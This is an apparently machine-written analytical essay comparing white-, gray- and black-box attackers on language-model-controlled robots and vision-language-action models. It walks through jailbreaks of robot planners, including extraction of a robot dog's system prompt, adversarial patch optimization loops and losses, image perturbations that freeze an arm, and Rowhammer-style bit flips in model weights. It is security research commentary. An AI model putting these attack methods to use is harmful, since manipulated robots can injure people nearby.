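# Attack strength and practicality: white-box, gray-box and black-box attackers on robots

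## Robots run by learned models and the three levels of attacker knowledge

A growing number of robots use a large neural network to carry out instructions given in ordinary language. The network has learned from text, images and sometimes recordings of other robots at work, so engineers do not write a rule for every task. Such networks now run robot arms, wheeled vehicles and at least one robot dog on public sale. Like a chatbot, the network accepts almost any input, and people other than the robot's owner can supply some of it. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks on these systems, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker may not need to break into a motor controller, because tampering with information the model relies on can be enough to make the robot produce the bad behavior by itself.

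Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a gray-box attacker knows some of it, and a black-box attacker knows nothing about its inner workings. A common view is that attacks requiring more knowledge are stronger but less likely to occur outside a laboratory. Judging that view requires knowing what there is to find out about a robot, which depends on how its makers built it.

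### One task, two designs

Two designs take quite different approaches to the instruction "Open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", an example from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023).

In one design, a large language model (LLM) acts as a planner above conventional control software. The model receives the user's spoken or typed instruction, a system prompt, and a description of the room, such as a map or a list of objects. The system prompt is standing text from the developer that typically lists the robot's functions. The model then writes a plan: go to the cabinet, open the top drawer, pick up the bowl, place it inside. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, call the next stage translation, in which software converts each line of the plan into a call to the robot's programming interface, or API. Controllers then work out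 the motor commands, the sensors register the outcome, and the planner can revise its next step.

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) built SayCan, an early and influential planner, for a kitchen robot at Google and described it in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. SayCan restricted the language model to scoring a fixed list of skills. For each skill, the model gave the probability that it was a sensible next step toward the instruction, and a separately trained function gave the probability that it would succeed from the robot's current position. The system multiplied the two probabilities, ran the skill with the highest product, added it to the model's prompt and repeated the process until "done" scored highest. In the drawer task, the language model might give "pick up the bowl" a high probability, but the system would not choose it because no bowl is in view and the chance of success is close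 to zero.

SayCan's low-level skills were themselves learned, but many later planners call ordinary code instead. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on the Jackal, a wheeled robot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as a planner on top of a mapping and control system with no learned parts. Even within one robot, the model can control some parts more directly than others. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid on which the language model sets target angles for the arm joints, but can walk only by requesting a heading or a short stretch forward from the manufacturer's controller, which moves the legs.

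The other design does without the list of functions. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is one network that takes the camera image and the instruction and puts out the movement directly. *OpenVLA* (2024) presents a public example with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. A vision encoder turns the image into rows of numbers, a small projector converts those into the form in which a language model receives words, and the language model, Llama 2, predicts what comes next. What comes next is a movement, seven numbers for the robot's hand and gripper. The developers divided the usual range of each number into 256 bins and assigned the bins to the 256 least-used entries in Llama's vocabulary, so the model "writes" a motion much as it would write a sentence. (The bins cover the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, which puts a ceiling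 on how violent any single step can be.)

In the drawer example, no written plan exists. The arm moves a little, the camera takes a new picture, and the network computes the next small movement. OpenVLA does this about six times a second on a consumer graphics card, so a 30-second attempt involves roughly 180 separate decisions. The model bases each decision on the current image alone (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025). Other VLAs produce a longer stretch of movement at once. π0, for example, generates a whole segment of continuous motion (*Embodied Operators and Benchmarking*, 2026). In both cases mistakes compound, because a wrong movement changes what the camera sees next.

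Newer systems often combine the two designs in layers. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a reasoning model breaks a job such as packing a suitcase into short instructions, sends them one by one to a VLA, and checks whether each step worked. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes the same shift in the Gemini line, from a model that reasons about scenes to one that directs VLAs. Most published attacks still target a single layer, and single-layer designs are easier to reason about.

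### Where an outsider can act

The most obvious way to attack the robot is through its instructions. An attacker who can reach the microphone or the app can ask for something harmful instead of the drawer task. Commercial language models are trained to refuse such requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. On a robot, the model's output must also be something the robot can carry out. Robey and colleagues note that jailbreaks designed for chatbots often produce calls to functions that the robot does not have, or actions that the surroundings make impossible. The term "jailbreak" fits a VLA like OpenVLA less well, because its robot training consists of demonstrations and contains no refusals to undo.

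A query is one input that an attacker sends to the model, together with the output that comes back. An attacker can query a chatbot with little effort and run many queries in parallel, but querying a robot dog that listens only to speech means saying a sentence aloud to one machine and then waiting.

An outsider can also attack through the scene in front of the camera, in two different ways. One is to leave a written note on the cabinet. The camera works and the model reads the words correctly, but it wrongly treats the note as an order. The other is to stick up an adversarial patch, a small printed or pasted image computed to disturb a model that sees it. To a person, the patch may look like colorful noise. Liu, Guo and colleagues distinguish the two attacks because they need different remedies. Making a robot see more reliably will help it resist patches, but will also help it read the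 note.

Inside knowledge helps an attacker most in computing a good patch. OpenVLA takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers once color is included. Anyone who has the weights (the learned numbers that make up the network) can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each of those inputs would change the model's output. The attacker adjusts the patch in the most damaging direction, recalculates and repeats. Without the weights, testing the inputs one at a time would take some 150,000 queries for a single picture, though better search methods need fewer. In a VLA, the gradient runs all the way from pixel to movement, while in a planner it stops at the function call because conventional code takes over from there.

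The data link between the camera and the model may be a cable inside the robot or an internet connection to a company's servers. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that intercepts camera data before the robot's operating system has processed it. The attacker does not have to alter the data. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that delayed or replayed sensor data may look valid if nothing certifies when it was recorded. If an attacker replays an old frame that shows the drawer open, the robot could push the bowl into the front of a closed drawer. Attacking the link mostly requires access to the hardware or the network, which is separate from knowledge of the model.

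An outsider who can read a model's weights can compute its gradients. An outsider can also plant a backdoor by changing the weights or slipping doctored examples into the training data, so that the robot puts bowls in drawers as usual until a chosen word or object appears. The weights are often easy to read. Anyone can download OpenVLA from Hugging Face, a public repository of models. Its developers built it from an ancestor model, Prismatic-7B, a vision-language model that itself combines openly available parts. A robot company that keeps its own VLA secret may still have started from an ancestor model that everyone can inspect. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps GPT-4o's weights private.

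Research on these routes is uneven. Of the 58 attack records that Liu, Guo and colleagues collected up to August 2026, 29 involve corrupted sensor data, such as altered pixels and patches, while networks and the software that passes messages inside a robot remain comparatively unexplored. They sensibly add that the number of papers measures research attention and is a poor guide to danger.

### Rollouts and the LIBERO benchmark

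Researchers test an attack by having the robot attempt its task many times, with and without the attack. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. The attack success rate is the share of rollouts in which the attack achieves its stated goal. For VLAs, that goal is often to make the robot fail.

Much of this work takes place in simulation, often using LIBERO, a set of 130 household-style tasks, each with 50 demonstrations by a human operator. Liu, Zhu and colleagues made it to study how robots carry skills from one task to the next, not for security research. According to *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), VLA researchers usually use it with a simulated Franka Panda arm and four suites of ten tasks. The Spatial suite varies where objects are placed, the Object suite varies which object to pick up, the Goal suite varies what to do with the same objects, and the Long suite, which some papers call LIBERO-10,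 combines several stages in each task. At 50 rollouts per task, the number used in *GIFT* (2026), one suite takes 500 rollouts and all four take 2,000.

LIBERO defines success by logical conditions. In the drawer task, the simulator ends the attempt once the drawer is open and the bowl is in it. This check is objective and easy to compute, which explains much of its appeal, but it does not distinguish between kinds of failure. An arm that freezes in mid-air and one that sweeps the bowl onto the floor count equally towards the failure rate.

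### The three levels as published

Robey and colleagues define the levels by the attacker's access and give an example machine for each. Their white-box attacker has access to the full architecture of the robot and language model, including APIs, weights and system parameters. The example is Dolphins, a self-driving language model from NVIDIA whose weights are public. Their black-box attacker has no access to the architecture and can only send queries to the language model, as with the Unitree Go2, a robot dog that takes voice commands. They tested RoboPAIR, their automated method of finding jailbreaks, on these machines.

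The paper's gray-box definition gives the attacker "limited access", but the limits it describes are those of the language model, which can guide the robot through a high-level API and cannot access controllers or output filters. Those limits are part of the robot's design and would be the same for any attacker. The account of the Jackal experiment is more helpful because it specifies that the attacker has access to the language model and knows the system prompt and the system's architecture.

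In a January 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues keep the three names but shift the emphasis from what the attacker can access to what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the system, including the language model's weights and the robot's whole API. A gray-box attacker might know which language model plans the tasks and what API it uses, but lacks access to low-level parts such as motor controllers and hardware safety filters. A black-box attacker starts with no knowledge of the system's internals and can interact with the robot only through user inputs such as voice or text.

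Neither set of definitions has an obvious place for a stranger who tapes a patch to a cabinet and never communicates with the robot. Other surveys draw the lines differently. For example, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge of the vision encoder alone as gray-box. Still, the definitions share a usable core. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the weights. A gray-box attacker knows part of it, such as the vision encoder, the system prompt or the API. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the internals and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs.

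### The claim to be tested

After their definitions, Huang and colleagues rank the three levels in a short paragraph. It comes down to three statements:

1. Full knowledge is the most potent means of finding a system's worst-case weaknesses, and the least practical. It typically stands for a malicious insider or a complete leak.

2. Having no knowledge is the most practical and common position, since it is that of any outsider. But the attacks are often weaker, because they rely on extensive trial and error.

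3. Partial knowledge, gathered from public APIs or by reverse engineering, balances considerable strength with practical feasibility, which makes it a highly realistic and dangerous middle ground.

The paragraph cites no experiments and seems to summarize what people in the field assume. The ranking is plausible because extra information cannot make an attacker weaker, since they can ignore it. But the ranking doesn't show how much the extra information helps or how hard it is to get. Because the second statement includes the word "often," one devastating black-box attack would not refute it. Refuting it would require comparing attacks at different levels of knowledge, preferably on the same robot and with the same goal.

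Huang and colleagues limit their survey to attacks on the reasoning and planning of LLM-controlled robots, and exclude attacks on vision and motor control. Applying their ranking to VLAs, which see, plan and move using a single network, therefore extends it beyond the systems they considered. The extension is still useful because published VLAs cast doubt on the first statement even before any experiment. An attacker can get OpenVLA's weights without an insider or a leak. It remains unclear how many working robots run those weights, or weights similar enough for an attack to transfer.

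## What attack strength and practicality mean

Huang and colleagues rank attackers by how strong and how practical their attacks are, but strength and practicality each cover several things that can vary separately. A patch may make a robot fail nearly every attempt at one task but have no effect in another room. Stealing a company's model weights may cost far too much for an attacker who wants to disturb one robot but be worthwhile for one who wants to disturb a thousand.

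### Four parts of strength

The lowest bar is to make the robot fail. In the drawer task, any serious mistake will do. An attacker who wants a particular action, such as freezing the arm or swinging it to the left, has a harder job. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* writes the two goals as optimization problems. Let F be the model, x the normal input, δ the attacker's change to it, and L a measure of how far apart two outputs are. Then, with δ kept within some size limit:

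- untargeted attack: choose δ to maximize L(F(x + δ), correct output)
- targeted attack: choose δ to minimize L(F(x + δ), output the attacker wants)

A targeted attack must produce the one wrong output the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), a study of image classifiers, calls targeted attacks a strictly harder problem for the attacker. They are easier to defend against, because the defender has to rule out only a specific mistake rather than every possible one.

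A 90% success rate for a jailbreak on a planner means something quite different from a 90% success rate for a patch attack on a VLA. A jailbreak is targeted by nature, since the attacker wants the robot to carry out a specific forbidden request, while patch papers often count any robot failure as a successful attack.

A strong attack should also work in more than one scene. A patch computed for a single picture may stop working once the bowl, the arm or the camera moves. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, address this by computing one patch over many camera frames and instructions. Their results also show how much an attack can lose away from home. One older white-box method caused failure in 99.5% of simulated LIBERO rollouts when they computed its patch on a version of OpenVLA trained on LIBERO, but in 78.8% when they computed it on a version trained on real-world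 footage. Another older method stayed at 100%. (Both the pictures and the weights changed, so the drop has two possible causes.)

Finally, the effect has to last, because each new camera image gives a VLA another chance to recover. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) saw an older patch push the arm off course only briefly before the robot typically corrected itself. Their attack score also gives partial credit for delay. A failed rollout scores 1, and one that finishes late scores the extra steps divided by the number of extra steps that would have used up the time limit. If a robot normally needs 100 steps, has a limit of 220 and takes 160 under attack, the score is 60/121, or about 0.5. Partial credit seems reasonable for a factory, where a robot at half speed is already a problem, but it makes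 the score higher than a plain failure rate.

### Correcting for failures that would have happened anyway

Robots often fail without any help from an attacker. To separate the attack's effect, researchers can run the same tasks without it, as a control, and calculate:

corrected success rate = (attacked failure rate − control failure rate) / (1 − control failure rate)

Suppose a robot fails 20 of 100 control rollouts and 60 of 100 attacked ones (these numbers are invented). The attack added 40 failures, and 80 control rollouts had succeeded, so the corrected rate is 40/80, or 50%. If a less reliable robot fails 50 of 100 control rollouts and 60 of 100 attacked ones, the corrected rate is 10/50, or 20%. Reporting only the attacked failure rate would give 60% for both attacks.

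The formula is equivalent to dividing the attacked success rate by the control success rate and subtracting the result from 1, which is convenient because many papers report the robot's successes. Wang and colleagues put a printed patch in front of a real robot arm and ran 50 trials per condition. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls. The corrected rates are 83% for the bottle and 86% for the tiger. Success fell by more percentage points on the bottle task but by a slightly larger proportion on the tiger task. With 50 trials per condition, the difference between the corrected rates is too small to mean much.

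The result depends heavily on the choice of control. Wang and colleagues compared the patch with an unpatched scene, but any new object in view can confuse a VLA. Han and colleagues found that OpenVLA failed 23.5% of LIBERO rollouts without a patch and 39.5% with a harmless one. For comparison, they adapted an older patch attack to work from queries alone, and the robot failed 42.3% of rollouts under it. The corrected rate for that attack is 25% when the control is the unpatched scene and 5% when it is the harmless patch. In two of the four task suites, the harmless patch caused more failures than the attack.

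Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report something similar in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*. A plain gray square covering 5% of the image cut OpenVLA's average success from 69% to 48%, and a square of random noise cut it to 49%. Each square eliminated about 30% of the robot's normal successes and required no computation.

Both controls are legitimate. A factory owner who wants to know how much damage a patch could do should compare it with the empty scene. But a harmless patch is the better control for testing how much an attacker's knowledge adds, because anyone can hold up a gray card, which is in effect a black-box attack that takes very little effort.

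For jailbreaks, the natural control is to ask for the harmful action directly. When Robey and colleagues tried this on the self-driving model Dolphins, it complied in 5 of 35 attempts, all of them requests to ignore a stop sign. PAIR, the chatbot jailbreak on which RoboPAIR builds, succeeded in 9 of 35. The corrected rate is (9 − 5)/(35 − 5), or 13%, which understates PAIR's effect. PAIR succeeded in only 2 of the 5 stop-sign attempts, where asking directly had always worked, and in 7 of the 30 others, where asking directly had never worked. The correction gives the exact share of failures that an attack turns into successes only if the attack never prevents a success that would have happened without it. That assumption is usually safe for patches, but it is worth checking when the control rate is high.

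### What an attack costs

Practicality also has several parts. The attacker has to get the knowledge, pay for any queries, reach the scene and avoid being noticed. A simple model of the total is:

total cost = knowledge cost + (queries × cost per query) + (placements × cost per placement)

An attacker can learn OpenVLA's internals with almost no effort because its weights are public, but learning those of a private model could be very hard if only an insider can copy it. Each query can cost money, take time and carry risk. A company that runs its model over the internet can charge for each request, limit how many a user sends, and notice customers who submit thousands of nearly identical pictures. The information an attacker gets from each query also varies. In their query-based experiments, Han and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit camera images directly to the model and read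 the predicted movements. An attacker targeting the Unitree Go2 robot dog has to speak to it and watch what it does.

A placement is one delivery of the attack to one robot, such as sticking up a patch or speaking a command. Some attacks require more careful placement than others. Pang and colleagues test their patch at random positions in the camera's view, so an attacker would not need to aim carefully. Wang and colleagues use the victim model to choose the spot where the patch will do the most harm, which makes the attack stronger but requires the attacker to reach that spot. Their printed patch was 18 centimeters square and stood on a support facing the camera.

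The formula has no separate term for detection because detection raises the other terms. If a cleaner throws the patch away, the attacker has to place another one. This is why Han and colleagues use an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary objects or pictures rather than colorful noise. A natural look could keep a patch in place for longer, though it has no direct effect on the robot.

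The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that obtaining a private model's weights costs $20,000, computing a patch without them takes 2,000 queries at $1 each, and placing the patch costs $50 each time. One attacker wants to disturb a single robot, and another a fleet of 1,000 robots that share the model.

| Illustrative attack | One robot | Fleet of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain private weights, compute one patch | $20,050 | $70,000 |
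| Use queries, one patch works on every robot | $2,050 | $52,000 |
| Use queries, each robot needs its own patch | $2,050 | $2,050,000 |
| Download public weights, compute one patch | $50 | $50,000 |

For one robot, obtaining private weights is the most expensive option by a factor of almost ten. Across the fleet, the attacker pays for the weights only once, so they cost $20 per robot. The better purchase then depends mostly on whether a patch found through queries works in every robot's surroundings. If it does, queries remain cheaper, but if each robot needs a new search, the weights are cheaper from the eleventh robot onwards.

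The ability to work across scenes is therefore part of an attack's strength and a large part of its cost. Success rates also affect which attack is cheaper. If patches computed from the weights disrupt 80% of the fleet and the shared patch found by queries disrupts 40%, the cost per disrupted robot is $87.50 with the weights and $130 with queries, so the attack with the higher total cost is cheaper by that measure.

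Placements make up most of the fleet cost in three of the four rows, and an attacker who can reach many machines through one channel could avoid most of that cost. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a single adversarial image jailbroke a large population of AI agents without being tailored to each one. Those agents were not robots in separate buildings, where someone might have to visit every site, but a fleet that downloads shared maps or pictures from one server would be closer to Gu's case.

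### Why knowledge cannot weaken an attacker

Extra knowledge cannot make an attacker weaker. Suppose two attackers want the same thing from the same robot, and one knows everything the other knows plus the model's weights. The better-informed attacker can ignore the weights and use any attack open to the other, so its highest achievable success rate is at least as high. Athalye and colleagues make the same point when they describe the black-box threat model as a strict subset of the white-box one.

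This is a sound argument, but it needs several premises:

- The attackers have the same goal. A white-box attacker who wants the arm to make one exact movement may well succeed less often than a black-box attacker who is happy with any failure.

- They face the same physical limits. Someone who has leaked weights but lives in another country knows more than a visitor to the factory and has fewer options. Neither attacker can do everything the other can, so the argument does not rank them.

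- They have unlimited skill and computing. The weights only help an attacker who can find a good attack with them, and the search may be difficult or slow.

- The extra knowledge is correct, and the attacker knows how far to trust it. Robey and colleagues could not be certain which version of GPT the Go2 was running, so they prepared attacks on two versions. An attacker who was wrongly sure of the version might do worse than one who had no idea.

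Even when the premises hold, the conclusion is about the best possible attack, whereas experiments measure the best attack found so far, so a published success rate is evidence of the minimum an attacker can achieve. Suppose a black-box attack spoils 90% of rollouts and the best published white-box attack on the same robot spoils 80%. This doesn't refute the argument, because a white-box attacker could also run the black-box attack, so the best possible white-box rate must be at least 90%. Athalye and colleagues list black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones among the signs that a defense is obscuring the model's gradients, which weakens white-box methods that rely on them.

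The argument also doesn't show how large the advantage is. If a black-box attack already works every time, the weights cannot raise its success rate, although they might make the attack faster or allow a smaller patch. The argument doesn't account for the cost of the weights either, and an attacker who buys them for $20,000 has spent that money whether or not the attack uses them.

I think the first statement in Huang and colleagues' ranking is therefore better supported as a claim about what is possible than as a prediction about published results.

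### Where the labels break down

Testing the ranking means sorting experiments into white-box, gray-box and black-box, and researchers do not use the labels consistently.

Since Robey and colleagues partly define gray-box by what the language model can control, a manufacturer could change an attack's label by redesigning the robot. Huang and colleagues avoid that problem by basing the label on the attacker's knowledge, but that knowledge can change during an attack. Before attacking the Go2, their black-box example, Robey and colleagues got the robot to reveal its system prompt, which listed 24 functions for movements and other actions. They then developed their jailbreaks offline, using OpenAI's API and the extracted prompt, and read them to the robot through its phone app. By that point they knew much the same kinds of things about the Go2 as about the Jackal, so the attack had become gray-box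 by Huang and colleagues' definition.

"Black-box" also covers very different amounts of feedback. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) splits the category into three settings for image classifiers, where the attacker can send only a limited number of queries, see only part of the output, or see only the label the classifier chooses. *SoK* (Suya, 2023), a review of black-box attacks on image classifiers, sorts them by the detail of the feedback, whether the attacker can send queries interactively, and the quality and quantity of other data the attacker holds. An attacker who can read a VLA's exact movement numbers gets much more detailed feedback than one watching a robot dog from across the room.

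Some attackers send no queries. The term "no-box" usually means that the attacker cannot query the model, but Huang and colleagues use it as another name for black-box, and their attacker can talk to the robot. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) describes an attacker who has neither white-box nor black-box access and cannot query the victim model. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also rules out access to the model's training data, leaving the attacker with a small number of samples that the model probably classifies correctly. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) allows no queries either, but its attacker has a relevant dataset and knows the general type of model. It notes that earlier work often called similar settings black-box transfer. The stranger who tapes a patch to the cabinet without communicating with the robot is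 this kind of attacker.

The patch attack by Pang and colleagues fits at least three labels. They call it black-box because the attacker never interacts with the victim VLA. It is also no-box, a stricter label, because the attacker sends no queries. But the attacker has the full weights of the public ancestor model and a set of images and instructions typical of the robot's tasks. If fine-tuning left parts of the ancestor intact, the attacker knows part of the victim, which is what gray-box usually means. How much stays intact varies between VLAs, so the right label could depend on a fact the attacker does not know.

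Counts of papers by label have the same problems. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* tabulates 65 works, of which 36 are black-box, 16 white-box and 4 gray-box, while 9 span several levels. The survey's list of representative techniques places one data-poisoning attack under all three headings. Li and colleagues use only the white-box and black-box labels in their table of attacks on visual perception. The small number of gray-box papers may partly reflect how people label their work, so it does not show that partial knowledge is rare.

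### An attacker who has the model but not the future

The attack by Wang and colleagues is the hardest to classify. The attacker sees only the opening frames, 40 by default, in tasks with limits of 220 to 520 steps, whereas earlier patch methods assumed that the attacker could optimize over a complete rollout. The attacker computes a single patch from those frames, and it stays in place for the rest of the attempt. The method chooses the patch's position using the model's attention, a measure of which parts of the picture the model connects with which words. It then adjusts the patch to draw attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to push the arm towards sharply curving paths.

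Wang and colleagues call this "partial-access gray-box". The attacker does not know the coming scenes but still uses the model's gradients and attention, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover fully black-box systems. Under the definitions used here, the attack is best described as white-box with a limited view.

The attack often succeeds despite the limited view. With 30 opening frames, its average success rate across the four LIBERO suites was 81%, compared with 55% to 59% for three older methods given the same frames. With only 10 frames, the attack's success rate fell to 59%. Increasing the number from 30 to 40 made almost no difference. The method also worked on Hume, a VLA with a different design, and compressing or blurring the images did little to stop it.

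The simulation results call for caution because they omit the unattacked failure rate, which readers need to apply the correction, and because some of the figures are puzzling. One older attack, given 10 frames, has a 12% failure rate on the Long suite, yet Han and colleagues found that OpenVLA fails about 46% of Long rollouts without a patch. Perhaps Wang and colleagues counted only rollouts that the robot completes when unattacked, but their stated definition includes every failure. The large drops on the real arm are easier to interpret.

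Timing is also a problem. Computing the patch took about 50 seconds on a high-end graphics card, compared with 351 to 783 seconds for optimization over a full rollout. OpenVLA makes roughly six decisions a second, so 220 steps take about 37 seconds. An attacker can pause a simulator during the calculation, but a real robot could have put the bowl away before the patch was ready to print. The attacker would probably have to watch the robot start a task once and hope that it does the same task again.

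## White-box attacks and the worst case

The limited-view patch by Wang and colleagues needs the victim model's weights, as do the older patches they compared it with. All of these methods treat the robot's movement as a function of the patch and search for a patch that makes it as bad as possible.

### From weights to a patch

The attacker starts with a patch of random colors and a collection of camera pictures with matching instructions, then repeats five steps:

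1. Paste the patch into a picture, at a slightly different angle or position each time.
2. Run the model on the picture and instruction, and read off the movement it predicts.
3. Calculate the loss, a number that measures how far this movement is from what the attacker wants.
4. Work backwards through the network to find how the loss would change if each color value in the patch changed slightly. These slopes are the gradient.
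5. Move every color value a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

As a formula, the attacker tries to

minimize over δ: E[ L( F( P(x, T(δ)), c ) ) ]

where δ is the patch, T a random change of angle or position, P the operation that pastes the patch into camera picture x, c the instruction, F the VLA and L the loss. E means the average over many pictures, instructions and placements. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) sets up the problem this way, with a limit on the patch's area, because the aim is one patch that works at any moment, from any viewpoint and in any scene. With averaging, a change that helps in one picture and hurts in the next cancels out, and the patch keeps mostly the changes that help everywhere.

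The weights matter most in the fourth step, where one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for every color value at once.

### Choosing a loss for a robot arm

The loss matters because a wrong answer from a robot may be harmless. The bins that OpenVLA uses for its movement numbers are only about 0.007 apart. The usual attack on an image classifier just pushes the model away from the correct answer, so it could succeed on paper while the arm still picks up the bowl. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, designed three losses with this in mind. (This is Taowen Wang's group; Xiaofei Wang's group made the limited-view patch.)

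Their first loss is designed to make the movement as wrong as possible. For each movement number, it is the squared distance between the model's prediction and the end of the allowed range farthest from the correct value. If the range runs from −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.3, the farthest end is −1, so the loss starts at (0.3 + 1)² = 1.69. A patch that moves the prediction to −0.2 lowers it to 0.64. The prediction here is the average of all the bins, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Using the most probable bin would not work as well because it changes in jumps, and a tiny change to the patch usually doesn't change which bin that is.

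The second loss considers only the hand's path through space and rewards movement away from the correct direction. The third loss is targeted and raises the probability of a movement the attacker has chosen. In the experiments, the chosen movement was zero, so that the arm would stop moving along one axis or stop turning.

In simulated LIBERO tasks, patches made with the first loss caused failure in up to 100% of rollouts on average, and those made with the second in 90%. The robot failed 23.5% of rollouts without a patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise. Corrected for the failures with the noise patch, the attack success rates are 100% and 86%. Patches made with the ordinary classifier loss also caused failure in more than 99% of rollouts, so the robot-specific losses barely changed the highest failure rate, but they did increase the error in the robot's movements. When the attack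 concentrated on one movement number, the average error was 21% of the largest possible error with the first loss and 14% with the ordinary one. The size of the error could matter more than the failure rate to a person standing next to the arm.

Much of this experiment was harder for the attacker than a white-box attack, because Taowen Wang and colleagues computed these patches on the version of OpenVLA trained for the Long suite and also tested them on the versions trained for the other three suites.

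The targeted results are harder to interpret because a failed task doesn't prove that the arm made the chosen movement. Failure rates ranged from 68% to nearly 100%, depending on which of the seven numbers the patch tried to hold at zero. The lowest rate came from a rotation that the tasks may hardly need. The recorded paths are better evidence of control because they show less motion along the attacked axis.

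On a real arm, the attack succeeded in just over 43% of 100 trials. Taowen Wang and colleagues give no failure rate for the same arm without a patch. If the 43% counts every failure, and the arm normally failed as often as the simulated one, the success rate corrected for those normal failures would be about 25%. The later limited-view patch succeeded much more often in its own real-world trials, but the tasks were different.

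Some of the finished patches closely resembled the joints of a robot arm. Taowen Wang and colleagues suspect that VLAs learn from too few robot types and camera positions, so a picture of a joint can confuse a model about where its own arm is.

### Freezing the arm whatever the instruction

An attacker may also want the robot to do nothing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *FreezeVLA* that inaction can be dangerous during surgery or in traffic, and that people could mistake it for normal standby. Freezing the robot also helps the attack last, because moving its arm may change the camera's view and spoil the attack.

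Their attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know what the user will ask for. The image therefore has to work against instructions it was not built for, including ones that make the model especially inclined to move. The problem has two layers:

minimize over x′ the maximum over c′ of L( F(x′, c′), freeze )

Here x′ is the altered image, which must stay close to the original, and c′ is a rewording of the instruction. L is low when the model gives a high probability to the output that stops movement. The method starts with a set of instructions and uses gradients to find the most influential word in each. It swaps that word for a synonym if this makes freezing less likely. Then it adjusts the image to freeze the robot under all the resulting instructions at once, and repeats.

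The experiments compared several attackers with the same access to the weights and the same limit on changes to the image. The figures are average freezing rates across the four LIBERO suites:

| Method | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients, one instruction | 17.0% | 20.1% | 2.5% |
| Gradients, many instructions | 92.0% | 49.0% | 25.4% |
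| Full FreezeVLA method | 95.4% | 73.3% | 59.8% |

On OpenVLA, nearly all the gain came from using many instructions. On π0, searching for wordings that resisted the attack, together with using more varied starting instructions, also made a large difference. If only the one-instruction attack had been published, π0 would look almost immune to an attacker with its weights.

These rates measure the share of images that froze the model, not the share of rollouts that failed, and all the tests took place in simulation. The attack changes color values across the whole image by at most about 1.6% of the brightness range, which is too little to reproduce on a printed card, so an attacker would need access to the camera data as well as the weights.

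### Searching over words

Gradients can also guide changes to the instruction. Words can't be adjusted gradually, since nothing lies halfway between "bowl" and "plate," but the model represents each word as a row of numbers. The gradient with respect to those numbers indicates which word has the most influence and which replacements look promising. The attacker tries those replacements in the model, keeps the best and repeats.

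*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) credits Jones and colleagues with being the first to use this kind of search against VLAs, building on a method developed for chatbots. They targeted the arm's movements and later extended the attack to models whose weights the attacker doesn't have.

VLAs usually don't refuse instructions, so anyone who controls the whole instruction can ask for a harmful movement in plain words. Optimized text is most useful to an attacker who can add only a few words or who wants a movement that no ordinary sentence describes.

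Yan and colleagues restrict the search to replacements that read naturally. Their method can make an object's name vague, change its color or size, loosen the description of its location, or add a negation. Some of these edits change what the instruction means. If an attacker changes "red" to "blue" and the robot fetches the blue block, it fails the original task but correctly follows the new instruction, so the failure rate in such a test partly reflects how well the robot follows altered instructions.

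### What aim is worth at a fixed budget

Most comparisons between informed and uninformed attackers change several things at once. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer to changing only the attacker's information. In its test, the attacker flips a limited number of bits in the robot's memory, chosen either with gradients or at random.

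The idea comes from a hardware fault called Rowhammer, in which a program reads one row of memory so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. If the program shares memory with the robot's model, the flipped bits may belong to its weights. The study stores each weight as a whole number between −128 and 127. Flipping one of its eight bits changes that number by anything from 1 to 128, so the attacker can calculate the effect on the weight exactly and estimate the effect on the robot:

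predicted change in loss ≈ gradient for that weight × change in the weight

A model with seven billion weights has more than 50 billion bits that an attacker could flip. The attacker computes the gradients in one backward pass and uses them to rank the possible flips by their predicted effect.

Three chosen flips cut OpenVLA's success on the Spatial suite from 88% to zero in 50 rollouts. The four suites took between one and five flips to fail, and the long tasks took only one. Each movement was only modestly wrong, but the errors built up over roughly 200 steps. A version of OpenVLA that predicts movements directly, without bins, also failed after one flip.

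Models that use flow matching, which refines random numbers into a movement over several steps, took far more flips to break. π0 failed completely after about 100 chosen flips, and the newer π0.5 after 300. Gao and colleagues investigated why but did not reach a firm conclusion.

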